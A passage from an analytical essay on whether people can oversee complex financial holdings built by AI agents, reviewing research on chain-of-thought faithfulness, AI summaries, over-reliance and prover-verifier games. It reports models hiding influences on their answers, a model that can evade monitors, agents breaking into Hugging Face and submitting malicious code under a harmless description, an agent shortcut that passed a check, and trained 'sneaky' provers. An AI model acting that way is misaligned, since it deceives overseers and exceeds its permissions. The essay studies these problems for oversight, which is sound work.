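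For version B, a tester could offer the agent the same loan without the interest discount. If the agent still accepts the guarantee, the discount cannot have been essential. If it refuses, the result fits the explanation but might fit other explanations too. Jacovi and Goldberg note a similar imbalance when researchers compare explanations of similar decisions. One mismatch can count against an explanation method, but researchers would have to check an enormous number of cases to prove the method faithful.

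A principal who knows every obligation in the holding can manage for a while without knowing the reasons behind it, but they can't reliably predict or correct the agent's next decision. If the agent signed the guarantee to get a small discount, it will probably sign another, and the remedy is a limit on borrowing. If it misread the clause, it needs better contract review. A principal who is given a false reason may fix the wrong problem.

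### How often models report what influenced them

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by controlling one of the influences on its answer. They add a hint to a question and, when the model changes its answer to match, check whether it mentions the hint. Reasoning models have plenty of room to mention it, because they write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

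*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion could sway a model's answer without being mentioned in its chain of thought. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed account of the agent's reasons should not reassure a principal much.

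Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and run, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 multiple-choice questions. There were 41,832 runs, enough for each model to attempt each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. A hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The low figures of 2025 are therefore not a fixed feature of reasoning models, although even the best model in the group failed to acknowledge the hint in about one case in ten.

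Where the acknowledgement appears may matter more to a principal. Using a keyword count, Young found it in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers. A principal who reads a two-page summary is reading the equivalent of the answer. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. But the answers may omit it because they are short and nobody asked for a list of influences. A keyword count cannot distinguish between these explanations.

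These measurements are rough. In earlier work by Young, three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Exam questions are also very different from loan negotiations. Still, a lender's draft contract could contain a similar hint, such as a remark that most borrowers accept the guarantee. An agent swayed by that remark could report the interest rate as its reason, and the principal would have no cause to doubt it.

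The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports newer measurements on a model OpenAI released in September 2026. In these tests, a second model reads what Astra wrote and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted cue changed its answer. When this monitor could read only the chain of thought, it generally did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter and sometimes nearly empty chains of thought that leave out the evidence the monitor needs. In two test settings, one on destructive actions and one on patients' opinions in health queries, Astra was harder to monitor even when its chains of thought were as long as its predecessor's. The cue shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale".

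In the health setting, however, Astra's final answers cited the cue more often than its predecessor's did, roughly the reverse of Young's pattern. In either case, a principal who reads only the reasoning or only the answer could miss the cue's influence. OpenAI also reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, although it considers the model better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses the need for auditing techniques that do not depend on the chain of thought.

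Fortune (2026) reports that several outside researchers object to Astra's "looped" design, in which data passes through the same layers of the network repeatedly. They fear that other companies will copy the design and take it further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. This is a prediction, and OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its own chain of thought. But a principal who plans to hold a complex structure for five years cannot assume that an AI's stated reasons will become easier to trust over that time.

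### An AI system that explains another

An explainer could also examine the agent's internals instead of relying on what the agent writes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this by using Claude Opus 4.1 to investigate circuits, which are groups of components inside a language model that together perform a task. One such task is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For each component, Claude proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments to test them and revised its view. The researchers ran each component's analysis three times, and Claude made 6,382 tool calls in all, an average of 14.2 per analysis.

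Human experts had already published explanations of the six circuits in the study. GPT-5 judged how closely the agent's explanations matched theirs. On this measure the agent looked competitive with the experts, though it did not consistently match them. But a simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass, did about as well.

The scores could not show whether the agent had worked out an explanation from its experiments, remembered it or guessed it. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit, it could list the components and their functions from memory, without running any experiments. It had not mentioned recognising the task during its analysis. On another task, Claude guessed a mechanism much like the published one but showed no sign of remembering the paper. GPT-5 showed signs of knowing the answers it was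 judging.

Haklay and colleagues then mixed scrambled data into the experimental results for the Mary and John circuit. Performance changed little with moderate noise but fell substantially once noise made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, so the system was relying at least partly on the evidence and not on memory alone. Some of the experts' answers were also doubtful. They had labelled one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but in a check of 150 examples it attended most strongly there only 42 per cent of the time.

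The same problem could affect an explainer of contracts. Most property loans are alike, so an explainer that has seen thousands of them can describe a new one fairly well without reading it closely. It would score well on ordinary loans but miss the unusual clause the principal most needs to know about. A tester could change a clause and see whether the explanation changes too, much as Haklay and colleagues did with noise. They also propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two components do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's behaviour. They call this a proof of concept, and it does not solve the other problems they found.

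### Errors and omissions in summaries

Tests on documents give clearer results because researchers can compare a summary with its source. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 public companies over 12 quarters. The agents could use only official filings and related company documents. Each memo was 900 to 1,200 words plus a short table, about as long as the two-page summary in version B. Software extracted 77,272 claims from the memos and checked them against the same documents.

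| Agent and model | Claims the documents contradict | Memos with at least one such claim | Expected share of memos if errors were independent | Contradicted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 1.77% | 36.94% | 68% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28% | 40.56% | 47% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.17% | 40.28% | 43% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 1.19% | 41.11% | 47% | 1.54 |

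A memo contains around 50 claims, so even an error rate below 2 per cent can leave many memos with at least one error. If each of *n* claims is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected shares in the table come from applying this formula to each agent's average number of claims. The observed shares are lower because errors cluster in some memos, most strongly for Codex, but about four memos in ten still contain a false statement, and the reader cannot tell which statement is false.

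Human reviewers agreed with the software on 188 of 200 sampled contradictions, which supports these figures. However, the paper is a draft, and the results for claims that passed the check are still blank.

Codex wrongly stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure. In a memo on the retailer Home Depot, for example, it reported in three sections that comparable sales growth was "not disclosed", although the earnings release gave an increase of 0.8 per cent. Qwen made this kind of error twice, and Claude and DeepSeek did not make it. In version B, the same error would be to state that the parent company has given no guarantees. This would be worse than leaving the subject out, because a principal who had thought to ask about guarantees would then not ask.

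*ContractEval* (2025) measured how often models made a similar mistake with commercial contracts, answering that there was no related clause when there was one. The rate was 1.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 7 per cent for GPT 4.1 and 25 to 28 per cent for some small models. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. But small rates add up over a large holding. If 40 clauses mattered and an explainer missed each with a probability of 2.5 per cent, it would have a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one. The models in *ContractEval* were also asked specifically about each clause, whereas an explainer writing a general summary has to identify guarantees without being prompted.

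Luo and colleagues counted false statements, so a memo that left out the worst fact about a company could still be counted as having no errors. *OmitEHR* (2026) measured omissions more directly, in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed possible omissions in 25 summaries, and in 24 of them both confirmed that at least one clinically meaningful fact was missing. The sample is small and patients' records differ from contracts, but in both cases somebody has to act on a short summary of a long file.

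A second AI system that checks the summary for gaps may not find them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single flaw. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202. An AI judge succeeded if it scored the flawed note lower, so guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight designs, judges succeeded in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 per cent of pairs with a removed fact.

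Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge has text to examine when looking for a false statement, but nothing to check when asked whether anything is missing. Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the original consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the two versions of this method caught only 24.6 and 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions. Physicians in a separate study caught omissions about as often as other errors, which suggests that missing omissions is more a weakness of AI judges than of reviewers in general.

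In an example from *AuditFraudBench* (2026), a model read a passage from MQ Associates' annual report and judged that it was not misleading because it contained no clear falsehood. Elsewhere in the same filing, the company had materially overstated its revenue and the money that customers owed it. The model could hardly have discovered this from the passage alone, but it could have answered that the passage was not enough to tell. In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a small model accepted a court summary that got the outcome of the case right but left out legally essential parts of the reasoning.

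Software researchers have made more progress on making explanations true than on making them complete. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, without access to the relevant code, gave false answers to 45 per cent of questions about software frameworks and sometimes cited files that did not exist. The paper's proposed system, which answers only from code it has retrieved and mechanically checks that its citations match, made no such errors. A principal could reasonably demand the same of an explainer, with a contract and clause cited for every claim, but a summary can still omit the guarantee even if every citation is correct.

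Missing information can be less harmful than false information. *Reversa* (2026) cites experiments by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation harmed AI models' understanding of code, while missing documentation did not necessarily do the same. One likely reason is that a model that has the code can work out what the documentation leaves out. A principal who has only the two-page summary cannot fill gaps this way.

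### Two pages for 400 contracts

Even an explainer that made no mistakes would have to leave out most of version B, because two pages fit only two and a half words per contract.

Explanations of AI models have a similar limit. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) treat completeness and faithfulness as separate properties, and argue that an explanation with both in full would equal the original model. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise write that an interpretation "by definition loses information". They still think explanations can be useful, and propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular purpose. A principal can also ask whether it covers enough for that purpose.

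How much a summary loses depends on the holding. Sixty companies that each own one debt-free flat can be described in a sentence and a list of addresses. The explainer can leave out sixty sets of company documents, and the principal loses almost nothing. Version B is harder to summarize because its contracts differ in ways that affect who pays and when. A short explanation therefore comes closest to being complete when the holding is already fairly simple.

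For the rest, somebody has to decide what matters, and there is often no settled answer. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models agreed only slightly more than chance (kappa 0.177). Two models given written grading rules reached 0.662, but these were different models grading a different set of details, so the rules may not account for the whole improvement. Human experts disagree too. Of the 250 possible omissions that the clinicians reviewed for *OmitEHR*, at least one clinician thought 141 were meaningful, but both agreed on only 71.

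A principal can also write rules. A rule to report any contract that could cost more than a tenth of the principal's money would catch the guarantee, but it would miss twenty contracts that each cost 900,000 dollars when property prices fall, for a total of 18 million. The principal could extend the rule to groups of contracts, but the explainer would then have to choose which events to consider and estimate which contracts they would affect, and the contracts do not contain those estimates.

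A longer explanation would help, and so would a short one with links to the details. But the explainer still chooses what goes on the first page, and that affects which links the principal opens. Nobody has to make that choice in version A, because all 12 positions fit on one statement. In version B, the principal has delegated it to the explainer, just as they delegated the choice of contracts to the agent.

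## Whether the reader understands or only feels informed

A better summary of version B would add this sentence: "If the collateral loses 20 per cent of its value, the parent company becomes liable for the subsidiary's loan of 15 million dollars." A principal could accept this the way most people accept the terms of an insurance policy, and even repeat it a week later, without any idea what would happen to their money if property prices dropped by a quarter.

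A stricter test is whether the principal can predict how the holding would behave in a case the explanation did not mention. Someone describes such a case, the principal predicts the outcome without consulting the explainer, and a lawyer works out the correct outcome from the contracts.

Suppose the collateral is a building worth 16 million dollars, and its value falls by 25 per cent to 12 million. A principal who read only the original summary will expect a bad year at one subsidiary, while one who read the extra sentence should at least know that the parent is now liable. A good answer also covers how much the parent must pay and when. Selling the building would leave the parent to pay 3 million of the loan, plus the costs of the sale, but the lender may demand the full 15 million before the sale. A principal who expects to lose all 15 million has forgotten the building's value, but it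 is also a mistake to rely on the building to cover most of the debt, because the demand for cash could bankrupt the parent before anyone finds a buyer.

The test also needs a case in which the parent owes nothing under the guarantee, such as a 15 per cent loss on the building. A reader who has learned only that the guarantee is dangerous will predict trouble at 15 per cent as well as at 25.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a similar test for the record of an agent's decision. A reader who took no part in the work sees only the record and predicts whether the agent would have chosen differently if some circumstance had changed. The tester then reruns the same model from the original instructions, with and without the change, and compares the results with the prediction. Some changes should make no difference, such as a new colour scheme for an app when the decision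 was about how users log in. Lumbroso offers a worked example and some episodes from his own practice, but no controlled results. A holding should be easier to test than an agent's reasoning, because the contracts determine most of the answers and nobody has to rerun the agent.

The principal still needs to be able to predict some things unaided, even if the explainer is always available and can answer a question about a 25 per cent fall in seconds. The explainer helps only with questions the principal thinks to ask, and a wrong answer will not surprise a principal who had no expectation of their own.

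### Overrating one's own understanding

People are often poor judges of whether they would pass a test like this. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic experiments, which Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work, using a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. They claimed less understanding after trying to explain the items, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later studies found it in experts as well as novices.

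The guarantee is a mechanism too, so if the finding about zippers also applies to contracts, a principal is especially likely to overrate how well they understand the guarantee.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants gave their first ratings before reading any explanation, so the experiments do not show how a summary would have affected them. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that people who watch an explainer video are particularly prone to overestimate what they have understood. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. A principal with an AI explainer on their phone would always have such easy access, but neither work measured the effect of an AI explainer.

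People also confuse being able to use something with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it. Similarly, a principal who can competently check balances, approve payments and freeze accounts in version B may mistake this for understanding how it works.

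In the original experiments, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to write an explanation. As a similar check before approving the guarantee, the principal could write down, step by step, what would happen if the building lost a quarter of its value. Many principals would get stuck at the second step, but they would at least learn that they had a question to ask.

### Experiments with AI explanations

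Early experiments with AI advice found that people often accept an explanation without being able to judge it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them false, which other people had written using Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible. Some workers saw only the claim, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw the claim with a short explanation by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two other groups saw combinations of material.

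| What the worker saw | Correct overall | Correct where ChatGPT was right | Correct where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Readers of the explanations were about as accurate overall as readers of the passages, and took about a minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were less accurate than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed a difference. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time, so these readers would have done slightly better by copying them.

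Even when an explanation is true, a reader who would have been equally satisfied with a false one has gained a correct belief but not much ability to judge the matter. Si and colleagues tried showing workers an argument for each side and, separately, showing them the passages along with the explanation. Both methods reduced reliance on wrong explanations, but neither made workers more accurate overall than the passages alone did.

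In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", which tries to make people think harder, for example by asking them to decide before they see the AI's advice. It reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. However, it helped participants who already enjoyed effortful thinking the most, and people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. A company that sells explainers would therefore have a commercial reason to leave such steps out.

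Explanations helped in some experiments and not in others. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer. A highlighted route through a maze does this because anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. A list of the factors that most influenced a prediction of reoffending doesn't let people check the prediction. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation allowed verification, then checked whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five comparisons where people could verify the answer, but in only three of the 24 where people could not. In those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, so the pattern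 may look stronger than it is.

These studies used models that are now long out of date, but a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which Lumbroso summarises, found much the same with newer language models. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, and people were better at telling the two apart when they had a source to check or noticed an inconsistency. Better models make fewer mistakes, which helps the principal, but this may make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people grow complacent with an agent that is nearly always right.

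### What developers check when an agent writes the code

Software developers are the closest current equivalent to the principal in version B, because they already supervise agents that produce more than anyone wants to read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most were very experienced, and 12 used agents daily.

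The developers did most of their checking on the finished code. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on this developer's exact knowledge of the code when making decisions. Another was content to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Hardly anyone watched the agent's reasoning while it worked, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Reviewing was tiring because each correction by the agent could change other parts of the code, so they had to review all of it again. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent quite a while working out how the code set it.

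To cope, they took shortcuts. Several checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one thought that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. Many skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd. When the code used a language or library they did not know, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

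That developer was as diligent as anyone could reasonably ask, and a principal reading a loan agreement is in much the same position. The other shortcuts also have counterparts in finance. A principal might read the agent's strategy instead of the contracts, or treat good quarterly returns as a passed test. Returns are a worse test than most software tests, because good results while property prices are rising don't show what happens when prices fall by 25%.

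Passi and Singh describe a case of this kind from a biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer passed the check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent reached its answer. Similarly, an agent that earns 7 per cent by collecting rent and one that earns 7 per cent by selling options report the same return until market conditions change.

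The interviews show that experts take these shortcuts, but not how many errors they miss as a result. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the company that employed the interviewers. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and they may be right, because a developer who read everything line by line would lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who write code themselves must understand the system they are changing, or they will fail. Reviewers of AI-written code that has passed its automatic tests can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. The same applies to companies and loans. A person who set up 60 companies by hand would have to learn what most of them were for, while a principal with an agent can own all 60 without learning what any of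 them are for.

Repetition adds to the problem. A principal who can refuse each contract before the agent signs it has real control over the first few. By the three-hundredth, they may still be approving the agent's requests but no longer paying attention to them, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls "approval fatigue". The paper also argues that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that supervision requires. It is a position paper, and some of the evidence it cites is preliminary, but a principal who holds version B for five years would have time to forget what they once knew about guarantees.

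### How METR's investigators read 70,000 messages

Like ordinary users, specialists with time and money may struggle to read the full record, because it can be long even for a trivial job. Passi and Singh mention five agents that exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart.

In August 2026, two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI agents had done when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had a far larger record to examine. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

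AI agents did much of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to inspect by hand, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to spot-check this work, but short passages made little sense without a lot of context, so they had to defer substantially to the agents.

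They did catch some errors, occasionally late. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

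METR still considers the AI help worthwhile, since the investigators could not have done a similar investigation in the time without it. But they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The investigators were specialists who distrusted their AI readers and knew what kinds of mistake to look for. A principal with a two-page summary has fewer ways to catch such mistakes, although 400 contracts are a much smaller and better organised record than thousands of improvised messages.

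### The comparison with lawyers and accountants

Many people who own sixty companies could not pass the prediction test either. They rely on a lawyer and an accountant who could, and don't follow the details themselves. If that is acceptable, it may seem unfair to demand more of someone who relies on an AI explainer.

The objection is right that people can do without understanding if something else protects them. Liability is part of what protects the clients of professionals. A client can sue a lawyer who negligently overlooks a guarantee, and the lawyer's insurer may pay. This gives the lawyer a reason to check carefully and the client some hope of recovering the loss. An AI system cannot be liable under English law, so the principal would need a claim against the company that supplies it. That company could accept liability by contract, and a principal should find out whether it does and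 up to what amount. If the limit were one year's subscription fees, the principal would bear nearly all the loss from a 15-million-dollar mistake.

Passi and Singh worry that responsibility is wrongly shifting to users. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control". If users cannot really follow what an agent does, they become what Passi and Singh call "moral crumple zones" and take the blame for failures that other people's decisions helped cause.

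Licensing protects clients in a different way, by requiring lawyers and accountants to pass examinations and allowing a professional body to end their careers for serious misconduct. Developers can examine an AI explainer, probably more rigorously than any lawyer is examined, but it has no career to lose. Professional rules also restrict conflicts of interest. A lawyer who negotiated a loan for the bank would not normally advise the borrower on whether to sign it, but nothing in the technology prevents the agent that arranged a loan from also explaining it to the borrower.

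An explainer could do best on track record, because it could have a published error rate on thousands of contracts, which no lawyer has. But models change faster than lawyers do because providers often replace them, and the record of last year's model is only indirect evidence about this year's.

These protections mean that someone who understands the structure has something to lose if the client is harmed, though they don't guarantee that the professional is right, as the failures of auditors and rating agencies have shown. A principal could try to get the same assurance by paying a lawyer to sign off on the explainer's summary. Because the lawyer would then be answerable for anything the summary left out, they would probably insist on reading the 400 contracts first.

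## Explanations a weaker reader can check

A principal who cannot sue the explainer, and does not want to pay a lawyer to read 400 contracts, could ask for an explanation they can test themselves. Fok and Weld's review suggests that these are the explanations that improve decisions. But the explainer may know far more than the principal and may not be honest, so the test has to work even when the explainer tries to cheat.

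Computer scientists have studied this problem since 1985 as the theory of interactive proofs. A powerful prover that nobody trusts tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, often random ones, and then accepts or rejects the claim. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the usual definition of a good method of checking, in which δ is a small probability:

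- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier, so Pr[accept] = 1.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, Pr[accept] ≤ δ for every prover, however clever.

A method of checking a claim can be complete in this sense even if the claim covers only one matter, such as "The parent company has given no guarantees", and leaves out everything else about the holding. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a principal can avoid ever being fooled by rejecting every explanation, or avoid ever turning down a true one by accepting them all.

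Soundness would answer the regress argument. With a sound check, the principal doesn't need to trust the explainer, because even a skilled liar has a probability of at most δ of getting a false claim accepted. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes checks for six families of formal problems, each with less than one chance in eight million of accepting a false claim. Nobody has a check like that for an ordinary loan agreement, so some researchers have tried to train AI systems to be checkable instead.

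### Training a model against a weaker one

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution got slower and less accurate.

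To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues had a large model, the prover, play a game against a small one, the verifier. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful and write a correct solution or sneaky and write a wrong one. The prover's goal in both roles is for the verifier to accept the solution. Each round of training has three steps.

1. The researchers collect equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to problems whose answers they know, and train the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
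2. They hold the verifier fixed and train the prover by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns it a reward. In the helpful role the prover earns the most for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

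As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, and its mistakes became harder to spot. In one late example, two flatmates are splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs 50 dollars and covers 400 square feet. The solution gets the area right but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Because of that one error, the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays 100 dollars instead of 75.

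The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. Kirchner and colleagues collected nearly 16,000 judgements under the 45-second limit, and people became more accurate and faster from round to round. This is encouraging for a principal because it suggests that developers could use a small model in place of a hurried human reader. But the sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge. That result comes from a pilot with ten people and some admitted design flaws, but it is a reminder that the same training also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

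The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correct answers. This loss is the legibility tax, the performance a system gives up to be checkable as well as correct. It resembles what a system loses under a simplicity rule.

The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because it was too weak to check anything. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. But if their explanation for the equally large verifier is right, a copy of the agent would be a poor choice for checking the agent's work.

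They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, even if the solution was wrong. In the early rounds, the prover kept learning to convince the verifier until fewer than one in five of its answers were correct. A company that trained its explainer only on customer ratings would risk the same result, and its customers are unlikely to get several rounds of retraining to help them spot wrong answers.

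### A separate solver and translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model find the answer and training another to make its working readable. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Their experiment comes closest to testing the idea of letting an agent build anything while a second system makes the result understandable.

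The solver is a model that Kim and Lee trained to get the right answer and then left unchanged. The faithful translator receives the problem and the solver's rough working, and rewrites the working as a clear proof. It must keep the solver's final answer, and its reward is higher if the verifier rates the proof as convincing. The sneaky translator's task is to write a convincing proof of a wrong answer. Kim and Lee give it the correct answer so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem. The verifier, a smaller model, receives the problem and a proof and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. As in the earlier game, the researchers train the translators and the verifier in alternating rounds, eight in all.

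Kim and Lee assume that the verifier moves first by committing to a way of scoring proofs, and that the translators then respond as well as they can. The game is in equilibrium when no player would gain by changing what it does. They prove that this happens exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is both complete and sound.

The proof starts with the verifier, which moves first. It would incur no loss if it classified every proof correctly, so it has no reason to choose a strategy with a higher loss. If some proof of a wrong answer could earn points from the verifier, the sneaky translator would switch to that proof, so the game would not have been in equilibrium. Similarly, a faithful translator that changed the solver's answer would gain by changing it back. The proof assumes that players can find their best move, which training real models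 only approximates. The theorem therefore establishes that the game has the right goal but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Solver before training | 9.6% |
| Solver after training | 57.0% |
| Trained solver plus faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game, with one model solving and explaining | 22.3% |

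The translation lowered the score by a tenth of a percentage point, or about one problem, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. If the same were true of holdings, a principal could keep nearly all the extra return from a complicated structure and still check it, and a simplicity rule would be hard to defend.

The figure for the ordinary game probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. It comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the older method, which used different models and several changes to the training. They cite a much smaller gap in the original work, about 60 per cent against 80. They also point out that the model in their ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof, which could have caused much of the loss. None of this affects the comparison between 57.0 and 56.9 per cent.

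But keeping the solver's answer is fairly easy for the translator, because its instructions include that answer. In this experiment "faithful" means only that the two final answers match, which they did 99.8 per cent of the time. The translator may describe different reasoning from the solver's, and the answer may be wrong. The solver got 43 per cent of the problems wrong, and on those a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer clearly. In the theoretical version of the game, it then tries to convince the verifier to accept a wrong answer, just as the sneaky translator does. The reward in the experiments differed slightly, deducting points when a wrong answer seemed unusually convincing. An explainer that was faithful in this sense to the agent in version B would repeat, in tidier prose, the agent's conclusion that the guarantee was a good deal.

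The more important claim is that the translated proofs are easier to check, but the evidence for it is thin. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and Kim and Lee observe that the faithful translator's proofs became shorter and better organised. They did no tests with human readers.

One of their samples shows why such tests matter. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, adds 42 and correctly answers 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's proof lists 42 books for yesterday and 126 for today, then gives 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's proof lists the same two numbers but gives 126 as the answer. The two proofs are almost identical up to the last line, and both omit the step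 that would show which is right. Any adult can supply that step here, but a principal would find it much harder to supply a missing step about who is liable for a loan.

The experiment used a solver from 2023 and a verifier from 2024, both small for their time. Larger models might write better proofs, so the models' size is not a strong reason for pessimism. The differences between the tasks seem more serious. A school problem is a few sentences long, and the verifier reads all of it along with the proof. In version B, an equivalent verifier would have to read all 400 contracts, which the principal wanted to avoid. Training also requires problems with known answers. Lawyers could supply answers on whether a contract contains a guarantee, but nobody has an answer key for whether a five-year investment plan is wise.

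### Verifiers at the limit of their knowledge

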